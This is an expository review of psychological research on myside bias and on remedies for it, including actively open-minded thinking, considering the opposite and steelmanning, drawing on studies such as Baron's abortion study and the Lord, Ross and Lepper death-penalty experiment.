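# Reducing myside bias: actively open-minded thinking, considering the opposite and steelmanning

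## Myside bias and Baron's study of reasoning about abortion

Myside bias is the tendency to search for, judge and produce evidence in a way that favours an opinion one already holds. A person may be showing it if she supports the death penalty and can list six reasons for it but only two against, or if she finds flaws in every study that contradicts her view and none in the studies that support it. The education researcher David Perkins and his colleagues named the tendency in the 1980s. Psychologists have since tried to reduce it by teaching people a standard of good thinking, by asking them to imagine the evidence pointing the other way, or by asking them to state an opponent's case at its strongest before answering it, which is known as steelmanning.

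Which remedy for myside bias should work depends on what causes the bias. In *Why teach thinking?*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (1993) argued that people reason one-sidedly partly because they believe that good reasoning is one-sided. His main evidence came from students who graded other people's thinking about abortion.

### Counting arguments and comparing ratings

The most direct way to measure myside bias is to count arguments. A researcher picks a disputed question, finds out where each person stands, and asks everyone to write down reasons for and against. Reasons for the person's own position are myside arguments, and reasons against it are otherside arguments. If someone writes six myside arguments and two otherside arguments, the difference is 6 − 2 = 4 and the myside share is 6 / (6 + 2) = 75%. A person with no myside bias would write equal numbers of each, giving a difference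 of 0 and a share of 50%.

A lesson's apparent effect on myside bias can depend on which of these two scores is used. If a lesson leads the same person to go from six myside and two otherside arguments to twelve and four, the difference doubles to 8 while the share stays at 75%. If the lesson only adds two otherside arguments, the difference falls to 2 and the share to 60%. In *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, Toplak and Stanovich (2003) compared the numbers of myside and otherside arguments that 112 undergraduates wrote on three issues. The students wrote more on their own side, though the gap was smaller among those with more years of education.

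The other common measure compares how people rate arguments or studies of roughly equal quality, some of which agree with them and some of which don't. The bias is the gap between the ratings. Someone who gives 8 out of 10 to an argument for her view and 5 to an equally good argument against it has a gap of 3. Such a gap isn't always a mistake. *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation* models the gap with probability theory and shows that a rational reasoner would also have one under certain conditions. An engineer, for instance, has good reason to suspect an error in plans for a perpetual motion machine before finding it.

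Researchers also disagree about how much the term "myside bias" should cover. The psychologist Keith Stanovich reserves it for questions on which two groups of people disagree. In *Two components of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking standards* (2024), Baron applies it to all thinking that favours whichever conclusion is already strong, and concedes that "myside" was perhaps a poor choice of word. By his definition, a depressed person who reads every event as proof of her own fault shows myside bias, even though the conclusion goes against her.

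### Thinking as search and inference

In Baron's theory, people think to resolve doubt about what to do, believe or want. They search for possibilities (candidate answers), evidence (whatever bears on how strong a candidate is) and goals (the standards by which they judge the candidates). Then they make inferences, using the evidence to strengthen or weaken each possibility in light of the goals. For a car buyer, the possibilities are the cars on sale, the goals include price and reliability, and the evidence comes from magazines, dealers, friends and test drives. Searching takes time and effort, and past some point more of it doesn't help, so the standard for good thinking can't simply be to consider everything.

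Myside bias can enter at either stage. In search, people choose sources that agree with them, as when liberals read articles by liberals. This would do limited harm if they allowed for it afterwards. A reader who picks ten columnists because they oppose a tax learns almost nothing from finding that all ten oppose it. But Baron argues that people tend to forget how they chose their sources, and shift their beliefs as if they had chosen them at random. He thinks the same happens when the source is a person's own memory.

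In inference, people already have the evidence but weigh it unevenly. Baron's most striking example is a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson, who gave high-school girls an article reporting that newly found scrolls contained evidence that the virgin birth and the resurrection were hoaxes. A subgroup of the girls who believed in the divinity of Christ became more convinced of it after reading the article.

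Baron contrasts myside bias with the standard of actively open-minded thinking, which requires people to look for reasons why a favoured conclusion may be wrong and weigh them fairly. The second general error he names is applying a rule of thumb without understanding its purpose. For example, pupils who have learned that the area of a parallelogram is base times height, without being shown why, will use the formula on shapes for which it fails.

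Baron argues that students need to be taught standards for thinking, not just given more practice. Unlike Latin or calculus, thinking is something students already do all day, so more practice without direction will rehearse the habits they have. A teacher therefore has to explain which kind of thinking is better and give convincing arguments for it. A student may still understand the standard and reject it, and Baron is content for schools to test only the understanding.

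One of Baron's examples is a history lesson by a high-school teacher, Kevin O'Reilly, about who fired the first shot of the American Revolutionary War. The class's textbook attributed it to an English volley, while Winston Churchill wrote only that someone fired in the confusion. The students proposed going to the eyewitnesses, and O'Reilly had copies of every known account ready. The accounts conflict, so the class could assign probabilities but not establish who fired first. Baron warns that such a lesson, if handled badly, teaches that everyone is biased and there is no truth to find. The teacher has to make sure that students notice what kind of thinking they have just done, by telling them if necessary.

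People apply these standards to others as well as to themselves. Baron remarks in *Actively Open-minded Thinking*, a short piece for university teachers, that students apply them to one another, and in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* (2018) he wants citizens to apply them to authorities and leaders. This suggests that researchers could find out what someone's standard is by asking her to grade another person's reasoning.

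### Grading other people's reasoning about abortion

In his 1995 study *Myside bias in thinking about abortion*, Baron asked college students to make notes on the morality of early abortion, as if they were preparing for a class discussion. They also evaluated notes for the same discussion by invented students, some of whom gave arguments on only one side and some on both. Baron could then test whether the participants' own reasoning was related to how they judged the reasoning of others.

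Most participants rated one-sided notes higher than notes with arguments on both sides, even when the invented student's position on abortion was the opposite of their own.

This second result is the more informative because it distinguishes a preference for one-sidedness from a preference for agreement. A grader who cared only about agreement, and gave one point for each argument she liked, would give 4 points to notes with four arguments on her side, 2 to notes with two on each side, and 0 to notes with four on the other side. The students in the study graded the mixed notes below notes that opposed them outright. A preference for agreement can't produce that order, so something about the presence of both sides lowered the grade.

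The two halves of the study were also related. Participants who favoured one-sided notes tended to write one-sided notes themselves. Baron had described the pattern two years earlier in the 1993 essay, where he drew the practical lesson that people most need convincing arguments about which ways of thinking avoid error. (The 1995 study looked at the quality of the students' arguments too. Some rested on a well-supported warrant, the step that connects a reason to a claim, and others on a warrant that a critic could easily attack.)

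If he is right about the cause, the person who gave six arguments for her own side and two for the other may know plenty of otherside arguments and have the energy to write them down. She may leave them out because she thinks they would spoil the work. Urging her to try harder could then make the bias worse, because she would put the extra effort into a one-sided case. Changing her mind about what good work is should help instead.

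### Is a mistaken standard the cause?

This interpretation is open to doubt because grading differs from thinking. A grader may reward finished notes for being clear or decisive, yet still consider both sides when making up her own mind. The correlation could also arise because people who habitually argue one side come to admire doing so, in which case the habit produces the standard. Or both may come from how a student understood the task. "Notes for a class discussion" could mean notes for working out what is true or notes for arguing a position. A student who understood it the second way would write one-sided notes and give high marks to one-sided notes without being mistaken about how to form a belief.

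Baron's second error fits this last possibility fairly well. Arguing one side is a sensible rule for an advocate. Someone who learned it in debates and persuasive essays, and then used it when deciding what to believe, would be misapplying a sound rule, like the pupil with the parallelogram formula.

The psychologists Christopher Wolfe and Anne Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, studied the bias in its original setting, written argument. They point out that a persuasive essay ought to contain more and better arguments for its own thesis, so an uneven count is not evidence of bias. They scored an essay as biased only if it left out the other side entirely. By that test, the person who gave six arguments for their own side and two for the other would not count as biased.

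In their first experiment, Wolfe and Britt asked 86 students at Miami University in Ohio to write about a proposal to require every student to take two years of mathematics, including calculus, linear algebra and number theory. All but two of the students opposed it. Wolfe and Britt assigned some to argue for the requirement and some against, told them their side either before or after they did their research, and gave them eight short web pages on each side. Half could read as much or as little as they liked. The other half were also told to read enough for a balanced understanding, including material for and against.

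Forty per cent of the essays ignored the other side. Students who had to defend the requirement, which almost all of them disliked, ignored the other side about as often as students who attacked it. On average, students opened about seven of the eight pages against their assigned position, but the omissions began in their notes. Among students who knew their side in advance and had no instruction to be balanced, 42% wrote down nothing from the other side, compared with 4% of everyone else.

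Some of these results support Baron. Of the students who agreed that a good argument includes information from the other side, 72% included some in their essays, compared with 48% of those who didn't agree. Students who left the other side out were also more than twice as likely to mention "facts" when asked what makes a good argument, as though enough facts would settle a question without answering objections. But the same results make it doubtful that the omission is myside bias in the ordinary sense. A student who ignores objections to a policy she dislikes, because a researcher told her to defend it, is following an idea of what an essay should be rather than protecting her own opinion.

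One-sidedness seems to be a poor idea even for essays. Wolfe and Britt had earlier examined 35 published opinion pieces. Nearly all of the longer essays mentioned the other side, as did every *USA Today* editorial and 70% of that newspaper's shorter opposing pieces. This somewhat weakens the objection that one-sidedness is simply good persuasion. However, these professional writers mostly mentioned the other side to rebut it, which a writer can do without ever considering that she might be wrong.

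The instruction to read for a balanced understanding cut the proportion of essays with nothing from the other side from 50% to about 28%. The whole gain came from students who argued for the view they already held. Of these, 14 of 25 left out the other side without the instruction, and 2 of 19 did with it. Among students who defended the unpopular requirement, the rate was 43% either way. Wolfe and Britt suggest that the instruction brought to mind a fuller idea of what an argument is. It may have, but the students who received it were no more likely than the rest to say afterwards that a good argument includes the other side. Their essays improved without a change in the standard they professed, which doesn't fit well with the view that one has to correct the standard first.

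A second experiment tested a direct way to correct it. Another 84 students wrote about the same proposal with a booklet of all sixteen arguments beside them. Some first read a one-paragraph lesson, "Know the Opposition", which told them to include the other side and explained how to use it. The lesson had no effect. One paragraph is a weak treatment, and the booklet left less room for improvement, since two thirds of the students who read no lesson included the other side anyway.

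Another lesson, "More Than Just the Facts", never mentioned opposing arguments, and its effect varied with students' scores on questions from a law school admission test. The share of essays that included the other side rose from about 46% to 71% among high scorers but fell from 90% to 57% among low scorers. Wolfe and Britt hadn't predicted this difference and advise caution about it, which seems right given that each group had only about twenty students.

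The standards people hold correlated with how one-sidedly they wrote, both in the abortion study and in the essays, but neither study shows that changing the standard changes the thinking. Later work adds to the doubt, because people who endorse open-minded standards on questionnaires don't reliably show less myside bias. A fair test would teach people the standard and then observe how they make up their own minds when they have nobody to persuade. The closest Baron's essay comes to such a test is a course Perkins studied, which taught students to be thorough and fair to both sides. It substantially reduced the imbalance in the arguments they listed, while a course in debating did not.

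## Asking people to consider the opposite

Baron wanted to change people's standards, while other psychologists gave people something specific to do as they judged the evidence. People who consider the opposite ask how they would judge the same evidence if it had pointed the other way, or think of reasons why they may be wrong. The best-known test of this remedy was an attempt to correct a bias that Lord, Ross and Lepper had reported in 1979 in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*.

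### The death-penalty study

Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study tracked murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so that neither conclusion had the better method overall.

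The students rated how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave an average of 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the one that didn't, a gap of 3.1 points. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3, a gap of 1.8 points in the other direction. Psychologists call it biased assimilation when people rate a study as better done if its result agrees with their opinion. After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further towards the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further away from it.

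Later research supports the ratings more than the reported changes of opinion. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the 1979 study online with 118 people and found rating gaps of 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents. Their participants also said that they had become more extreme. But everyone in the 1979 study had read one study on each side, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned other participants to different mixtures of evidence, including two studies on the same side. People moved towards the evidence they read, whichever view they had started with. Among those with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study that found the reverse lowered it by about as much. Kuhn and Lao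 (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded that mixed evidence makes some people more extreme, but not often.

A person can rate a study as badly done and still shift her beliefs towards its conclusion, so a remedy that makes her ratings of studies fairer may not change what she believes.

### The 1984 experiments

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) traced several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities at odds with their current beliefs. They credited Francis Bacon with noticing this failure first. They tested their remedy, asking people to consider the opposite, in two experiments with 150 participants in all.

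The first experiment dealt with biased assimilation of new evidence on a social issue. The researchers told some participants to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study's quality the same if it had reached the opposite conclusion. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They also tried to get the same effect without telling participants to consider the opposite, by using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

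The second experiment applied the same approach to bias in how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Suppose a woman has heard that a new colleague is outgoing. If she checks by asking him what he enjoys about parties, even a shy man will probably think of something, and she will take his answer as confirmation. If she had considered the opposite, she might also have asked when he prefers to be alone.

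In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced the bias more than the request to be fair did. This makes it less likely that participants were simply trying to please the researcher. A request to be unbiased makes it obvious what the researcher hopes to see, so participants eager to please should have responded to it at least as strongly.

One plausible reason for the difference is that most people already think they are being fair. In one of the invented death-penalty studies, as Guess and Coppock reproduced it, murder rates were higher in the state with the death penalty in eight of ten pairs of neighbouring states. Critics then objected that ten other pairs might have given a different result. A supporter of the death penalty who rejects the study on those grounds may sincerely believe that she is being objective, and a request for objectivity gives her no reason to change her rating.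 If she asks whether she would have raised the same objection had the murder rates come out the other way, she may notice that she wouldn't have. (Macpherson and Stanovich later studied the plain request to be unbiased in its own right.)

The engineer who doubts the perpetual motion machine would fail this check too, though her doubt is reasonable.

More recent work on hypothesis testing is consistent with the second experiment. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (2025) used a puzzle in which people see three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. People tend to propose triples that fit their first guess. Participants trained to think in opposites solved the puzzle significantly more often. But people have held their guess in a number puzzle for only minutes and have little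 attachment to it, so they can give it up much more easily than a view on the death penalty.

The same reservation applies to much of the other favourable evidence. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, call considering the opposite a widely successful strategy. In one of their examples, people became less overconfident about trivia answers after listing reasons the answers might be wrong. In another, people showed less hindsight bias after explaining how a scientific finding might either replicate or fail to replicate.

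### Perkins's course and his prompts

*Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) reports experiments on political and social questions that Perkins and his assistants ran between 1983 and 1986, at about the same time as the work of Lord, Lepper and Preston. Perkins counted arguments instead of comparing ratings. He finished the report for the US National Institute of Education in February 1986, but it remained unpublished until Baron, as a journal editor, printed it for its historical importance.

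Perkins taught 37 pupils at three high schools a course of 16 one-hour lessons over four weeks. They practised producing many reasons, finding reasons against their own position, and checking whether a set of reasons was true, relevant and complete. Before and after the course, the pupils gave a snap judgment on a disputed issue and then wrote down all their thoughts about it. Two judges counted the arguments without knowing which answers came from before the course. Perkins also gave this kind of test to students in four existing programmes that seemed likely to improve reasoning.

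The table gives the average score before each programme, with the change by the end in brackets. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The myside ratio is the myside share written as a decimal.

| Programme | Students | Myside arguments | Otherside arguments | Myside ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins's reasoning course | 37 | 2.6 (+0.4) | 1.2 (+1.1*) | 0.8 (−0.2*) |
| High-school debate | 33 | 2.7 (+1.0*) | 0.5 (0.0) | 0.8 (0.0) |
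| Liberal arts with critical thinking | 35 | 2.4 (+0.6*) | 0.9 (+0.4) | 0.8 (−0.1) |
| Graduate course in educational design | 27 | 3.0 (0.0) | 1.1 (+0.5) | 0.7 (0.0) |
| First year of law school | 41 | 4.1 (+0.1) | 0.9 (+0.3) | 0.8 (0.0) |

The debate class result is surprising because debaters may have to argue both sides of a question in the same weekend, and the teaching stressed attention to both. After two semesters, the pupils wrote one more argument for their own view and no more against it. Knowing how to argue either side evidently didn't lead them to do so when nobody had assigned them a side.

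The reasoning course looks much better, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Perkins compared the pupils with their own earlier scores and had no matching group that took the tests without the course. The pupils had also just spent a month practising what the tests measured, taught by his assistants. They may have written otherside arguments because they knew somebody would look for them.

In another experiment, an interviewer worked with 20 high-school pupils one at a time. Each pupil first listed thoughts about an issue such as school funding or a freeze on nuclear weapons. The interviewer explained that the aim was to show what good thinking is, not to persuade anyone. The pupils still gave, on average, about 3.5 myside arguments and only 0.7 otherside arguments. Students in Baron's abortion study may have been one-sided because they thought their notes were preparation for arguing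 a position, but these pupils were one-sided even after being told that persuasion was not the aim.

The interviewer then asked a series of general questions to draw out more arguments on both sides, without suggesting any. On average, the pupils added 3.8 myside arguments and 4.9 otherside arguments, which raised the otherside share from 16% to 45% of the total. The prompting brought out most of the otherside arguments that the pupils considered strongest. When they picked their two strongest otherside arguments, an average of 1.55 came from the prompted ones, compared with 0.38 for their two strongest myside arguments.

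The pupils' opinions changed much less than their lists did. Only three of the 20 changed position. Of the 17 who didn't, four became more confident and one became less so. There was no unprompted comparison group, so it's hard to tell whether the questions caused even those three changes. It's also unclear how many pupils should have changed position. Perkins chose issues with substantial arguments on both sides, and a person who has considered them all may reasonably keep her original view.

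The pupils had also begun by listing their own advice for thinking well. Five of them recommended considering pros and cons, and others mentioned looking at all viewpoints. But pupils who offered more advice gave a smaller share of otherside arguments at first (a correlation of −0.44). This counts against the view that people mainly lack the right standard. Perkins suggests that the pupils may not have connected their advice with the issues, because he had asked for advice about decisions while the issues concerned what is true.

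Perkins also checked whether a plain request would work as well as the long interview. Another 20 pupils wrote about one issue and were then told to give as many reasons as possible on both sides of a second. Otherside arguments rose from 0.8 to 2.0, while myside arguments fell from 3.1 to 2.5, a drop that could be chance. The gain in otherside arguments was much smaller than the interview's, although some pupils may have had to rush. It was almost exactly the same as the gain from the 16 lessons. The advantage of the course seems to be that pupils looked for otherside arguments on a test without being told to.

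### Moderation and accuracy

There are several explanations of why considering the opposite works, and they differ on whether it should make people more accurate or only more moderate.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), explain why considering the opposite works by which facts come to mind. They studied anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. On their account, someone who sees a high price for a car thinks mostly of facts that would justify a high price. Listing reasons why the number is wrong makes the contrary facts easier to recall. In one of their experiments, experts who listed arguments against a number were less influenced by it. If this explanation is right, the exercise should usually improve judgment, because people use more of what they know. Perkins's pupils, who had good otherside arguments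 they hadn't thought to mention, fit this explanation well.

Axt and To describe two less favorable possibilities. People may simply average their own view with the opposite one, or they may become less certain and choose a middle answer to express that. Either would make judgments more moderate, whether or not moderation was warranted.

Suppose a woman estimates a 90% chance that a policy will work, then considers the opposite, makes a second estimate of 10%, and averages the two to get 50%. If the evidence supports 60%, averaging reduces her error from 30 points to 10, but if it supports 90%, averaging increases her error from zero to 40 points.

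Axt and To describe an experiment that shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Participants saw information about firefighters in which risk-taking was unrelated to success at the job. People who had to explain two possible relationships, such as a negative one and none at all, judged the information more accurately than people who explained only one. But the correct answer, no relationship, was also the middle answer, so moving to the middle would have looked the same as reasoning better. In a more informative follow-up, the benefit disappeared when the alternative was implausible, whereas people who averaged blindly would have moved towards an implausible alternative too.

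Averaging can work well when the task is to estimate a quantity. In another experiment in the same review, participants guessed things like the weight of a grand piano, then averaged their guess with one they imagined from a person who disagreed with them. This brought them closer to the truth than averaging with an imagined person who agreed, because the error of someone who disagrees is more likely to fall on the other side of the true value. If the piano weighs 400 kg and the two guesses are 300 and 460, the average is 380, an error of 20. If the guesses are 300 and 340, the average is 320, which is worse than the second guess alone.

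Another explanation is that people judge an outcome to be likely when they can easily imagine how it might come about. This implies that asking for too many opposing reasons could backfire. Someone who thinks of two objections quickly but struggles to find an eighth might conclude that there is little to say against her view. The four pupils who grew more confident during Perkins's interviews would fit that pattern, but they had also been adding arguments for their own side, which could explain their growing confidence just as well.

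### Anchors and retracted claims

Two recent experiments give a better idea of how large the effects are. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, Wong (2024) asked 406 people with experience of evaluating suppliers to rate a company's current performance from 1 to 9. They first saw the company's previous cost score, which was either 8 or 2. Some also had to give two reasons why the old score was too high or too low.

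Among people who weren't asked for reasons against the score, those who had seen the high score rated the company's current cost performance at 6.21, and those who had seen the low score rated it at 4.58, although both groups read the same information about it. Giving reasons against the high score lowered the cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75, about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.33). Ratings of quality and willingness to use the supplier again fell by similar amounts, while ratings of service and delivery didn't change significantly. Giving reasons against the low score had no significant effect on any rating. Even the three positive results are weak, because Wong used one-sided tests, and none would pass the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test.

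A workshop for software architects had similarly mixed results. Under its rules, described in *Debiasing architectural decision-making* (2022), whoever proposes a design must name one disadvantage, and one team member watches for remarks that dismiss new information without justification. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) reports a later experiment with students and practitioners. The workshop significantly reduced anchoring but did not significantly reduce confirmation bias, which is closer to myside bias.

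In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, Siebert and Siebert (2023) tested whether considering the opposite helps people abandon a belief after the evidence for it is retracted. Participants read a study and case histories suggesting that firefighters who take risks are better at their jobs, then learned that the researchers had made them up. Of 366 participants, 251 still believed the claim to some degree. Some of these 251 then had to write at least three arguments for the opposite conclusion.

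On a seven-point scale, people who wrote opposing arguments ended 0.78 points above the opinion they had held before reading anything, compared with 1.19 points for people who did an unrelated task (d = 0.43). The exercise removed about a third of the false belief's remaining influence. A short explanation of why beliefs persist after the evidence for them is gone worked equally well and took less effort.

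Reading three ready-made opposing arguments worked far better (d = 1.36) and returned people's beliefs almost exactly to where they had started. This may partly reflect the quality of the arguments, since people who write their own can satisfy the instruction with weak ones. Steelmanning is more demanding because it requires the strongest version of the opposing case. The near-perfect return is less impressive than it looks, however, because the ready-made arguments claimed that cautious firefighters do better, and the retracted study had given no evidence for that either. Readers may have ended up in the right place only because a push towards one unsupported conclusion offset their belief in another.

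## Telling people to be unbiased, and who is less biased

Asking people to be fair gives them a goal but no help in reaching it, and in the 1984 experiments it worked less well than asking them to consider the opposite. Drummond and Fischhoff (2019) tested whether people judge evidence more fairly just after practising the skills for judging it, in *Does “putting on your thinking cap” reduce myside bias*.

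### Warming up and following instructions

Drummond and Fischhoff recruited supporters and opponents of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US law that extended health insurance. Each participant read a news-style article about one of two real studies of the law. The studies used similar methods, but one article reported that the law had given more young adults access to health care, and the other reported that it hadn't. Participants then rated the study from 1 to 7 on qualities such as how convincing its evidence was and how carefully the researchers had conducted it.

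Some participants first did 11 short scientific reasoning problems as a warm-up. In the third experiment, another group did the warm-up and was also told to apply their scientific thinking skills to the quality of the science and the strength of the evidence. The table gives the myside gap, which is the difference between the average ratings of agreeing and opposing evidence.

| Experiment | Participants | No warm-up | Warm-up | Warm-up and instruction |
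|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | 0.18 | 0.31 | – |
| 2 | 870 | 0.66 | 0.65 | – |
| 3 | 824 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The warm-up alone never reduced the gap significantly, though it did improve people's reasoning. In the second experiment, 81% of those who had warmed up identified the study's real weakness from three options, compared with 73% of those who hadn't. But people could identify the weakness and still rate the study by whether they liked its result.

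When people received both the warm-up and the instruction, the gap fell by about half, a significant change. Drummond and Fischhoff conclude that people need a clear signal to use the skills they have. The combination worked once, but it's unclear how much the instruction contributed, because the gap was only a tenth of a point larger after the warm-up alone, and nobody received the instruction without the warm-up.

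A similar instruction failed in *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* (2009), a study from the University of Plymouth. The study examined belief bias, in which people's knowledge of the world interferes with their judgment of whether an argument is sound. Participants learned the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more trustworthy than small ones, and then judged everyday arguments. Belief bias disappeared when they justified an argument's strength in writing, but returned when they rated the argument on a scale. Telling them to ignore context when reasoning didn't reduce the bias in these ratings.

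Similarly, in the health-care experiments, people's ratings depended on their politics, but their choice of the best criticism didn't. People can answer a rating scale from a general impression, but they have to look at the study to answer a question about a specific flaw.

### Intelligence and the need for a signal

Stanovich and his colleagues explain who benefits from instructions to be unbiased by separating two steps. A person first has to notice that her opinion may interfere with a task. She then has to set that opinion aside while she evaluates the argument, a step they call decoupling. On their account, intelligence helps with decoupling, which takes mental effort, but does little to help her notice the need for it.

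Logic tests usually make it obvious that participants need to set aside their beliefs, because the instructions tell them to assume the premises are true even if they seem false. For example, participants might read that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, and judge whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. The correct answer is yes. More intelligent people do better on such problems.

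Most studies of myside bias give no such warning. In one experiment, Stanovich and the psychologist Richard West told people in the United States that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. 78.4% said the United States should ban the car. A second group read that Germany was considering a ban on the Ford Explorer, an American car, because of the same danger, and 51.4% supported that ban. The risk figure was real and came from data on the Explorer. The difference in support was as large among people above the median in intelligence as among those below it.

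However, the two versions differed in more than nationality. The German car was not named, while many participants must have known the Explorer and perhaps ridden in one. Some of the 27-point difference may come from familiarity, and if so, there is less reason to expect a smaller difference among intelligent people.

Other methods give the same result, though. Stanovich and West looked at 15 questions on which people's beliefs suited their own circumstances or loyalties. Smokers, for instance, were less likely to acknowledge the harm of second-hand smoke. More able participants showed no less bias on any of the 15 questions. Macpherson and Stanovich (2007) measured myside bias in the arguments people produced and in how they evaluated evidence, and found that both measures had near-zero correlations with cognitive ability. In Perkins's experiments, more intelligent participants were slightly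 more one-sided. Much of this research used university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, so it could have missed a modest relationship.

The idea that people only need a signal has less support. If it were right, good reasoners should have gained most from Drummond and Fischhoff's instruction, since they had the most skill to apply. Drummond and Fischhoff found no sign of this. In their third experiment, people who did better on the reasoning problems actually showed a larger myside gap. (Their problems measured scientific reasoning rather than intelligence, and a difference of this kind is hard to detect even with 800 people.)

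A signal also doesn't seem to be enough when people care about the conclusion. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which Vladimíra Čavojová and her colleagues asked 387 people in Slovakia and Poland for their views on abortion, then gave them 36 logic problems. The researchers told them to treat the premises as true, as in the cigarette example, but their views on abortion still interfered with their judgments of the logic.

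### Open-minded people are not less biased

One might expect people who value open-mindedness to be less biased. Researchers measure how much people endorse the standards of actively open-minded thinking with a questionnaire called an AOT scale. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) recommends a version with 13 statements. One is that people should always consider evidence against their opinions. Another, which lowers the score of anyone who agrees with it, is that changing your mind is a sign of weakness.

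Scores on an earlier version of the scale correlated with all 20 parts of a broad test of rational thinking that Stanovich's group built. They predicted performance on 17 of the parts even after accounting for cognitive ability. People with high scores are also less superstitious and less likely to believe conspiracy theories.

But the scores don't predict myside bias, the error that actively open-minded thinking is mainly supposed to prevent. Stanovich and Toplak call this a paradox. In the 2007 study, Macpherson and Stanovich found no significant correlation between either of their two measures of bias and either an AOT scale or a questionnaire about how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Other laboratories have found similar results. In one survey on climate change, liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more than those with low scores, although a later study didn't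 find this.

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, looked for the same link with a different measure. In their first study, 274 American Democrats and Republicans judged whether 80 political headlines were true. In the second, 222 mostly British participants judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Half the items were false, and equal numbers favoured each side.

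The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true from false from how readily they accept a claim. Let H be the share of true items a person accepts and F the share of false items she accepts. The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

- truth sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
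- acceptance threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose a Democrat accepts 84% of the true headlines that favour her party and 50% of the false ones. For these headlines, her sensitivity (how well she tells true from false) is 1, and her threshold (how much she demands before accepting a claim) is −0.5. Of the headlines that favour Republicans, she accepts 50% of the true ones and 16% of the false ones, so her sensitivity is still 1 but her threshold rises to 0.5. Her myside bias is the difference between the thresholds, 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. In the real data, this bias averaged 0.66 for politics and 0.90 for vaccines.

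People with higher AOT scores were better at telling true from false in both studies, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.37, but they weren't reliably less biased. In the political study they were slightly more biased (0.13), but this disappeared once Hubeny and colleagues took party into account. In the vaccine study they were slightly less biased (−0.12), which could be chance. With samples of this size, a small protective effect is still possible, but it would be much weaker than the effect on accuracy.

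### Explaining the missing link

The questionnaires could be at fault. Stanovich and Toplak point out that people asked about revising their "beliefs" must decide which beliefs to think about. Someone who thinks of preferring Pepsi to Coke can easily agree that beliefs should change with the evidence, while a religious person may think of her belief in God. When researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between AOT scores and religious belief shrank from −0.42 to −0.20, so the answers depend a good deal on which beliefs people have in mind. But the questionnaires predict many other reasoning errors, so poor measurement can't be the whole explanation.

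Stanovich and Toplak put more weight on how strongly people hold the beliefs involved. AOT scores do predict resistance to belief bias, which typically involves ordinary knowledge. You would easily accept that roses on another planet were always brown, but if you heard that people there considered the left-handed morally inferior, you would want to argue. Your belief that left-handed people have equal worth is a conviction, a belief with emotional commitment behind it, and Stanovich and Toplak think myside bias arises mainly from convictions.

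They also distinguish beliefs that evidence can settle, such as how much the US government spends on health care, from those it can't, such as whether Americans spend too much on it. They say belief bias involves the first kind and myside bias the second. The misinformation studies don't fit this neatly, because people favoured their own side even when judging whether a headline was true, which is a factual question. Myside bias seems to depend on whether a claim supports or threatens a conviction, even if the claim is easy to check.

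Baron responds to the paradox in a similar way. He regards AOT scales as measures of the standards people endorse, and says that people may endorse a standard and follow it in most areas, but not where they are strongly committed. This is plausible, but it could explain away almost any failure to find a link between AOT scores and myside bias. Researchers could test it by measuring commitment separately. If Baron is right, high AOT scores should go with less myside bias on questions people care little about, and the relationship should weaken as commitment grows.

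People may not even endorse the standard consistently. In the four studies in *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking*, Baron and Streicher asked people whether someone should look for drawbacks of a favoured option in particular cases, such as choosing a flatmate for a year or picking a route to drive. People who supported this more than others in one case tended to do so in other cases too. But their scores on the general AOT scale didn't consistently predict their answers about particular cases. Some of the gap between endorsing open-minded thinking in general and practising it may therefore arise before people have to apply the standard to their own opinions.

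The third explanation is that myside bias varies more from belief to belief than from person to person. In Toplak and Stanovich's study of three issues, students who were very one-sided on one issue weren't especially one-sided on the others. This limits how well any questionnaire about general habits could predict bias on a particular issue. If people's bias on one issue correlates only 0.1 with their bias on another, a perfect measure of what the issues have in common would correlate at most √0.1, or about 0.32, with bias on a single issue, and an ordinary questionnaire would do worse.

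Stanovich and Toplak suggest studying which properties make beliefs resistant to contrary ideas. A simpler possibility is that everyone is committed to their views on a few subjects, and those subjects differ from person to person.

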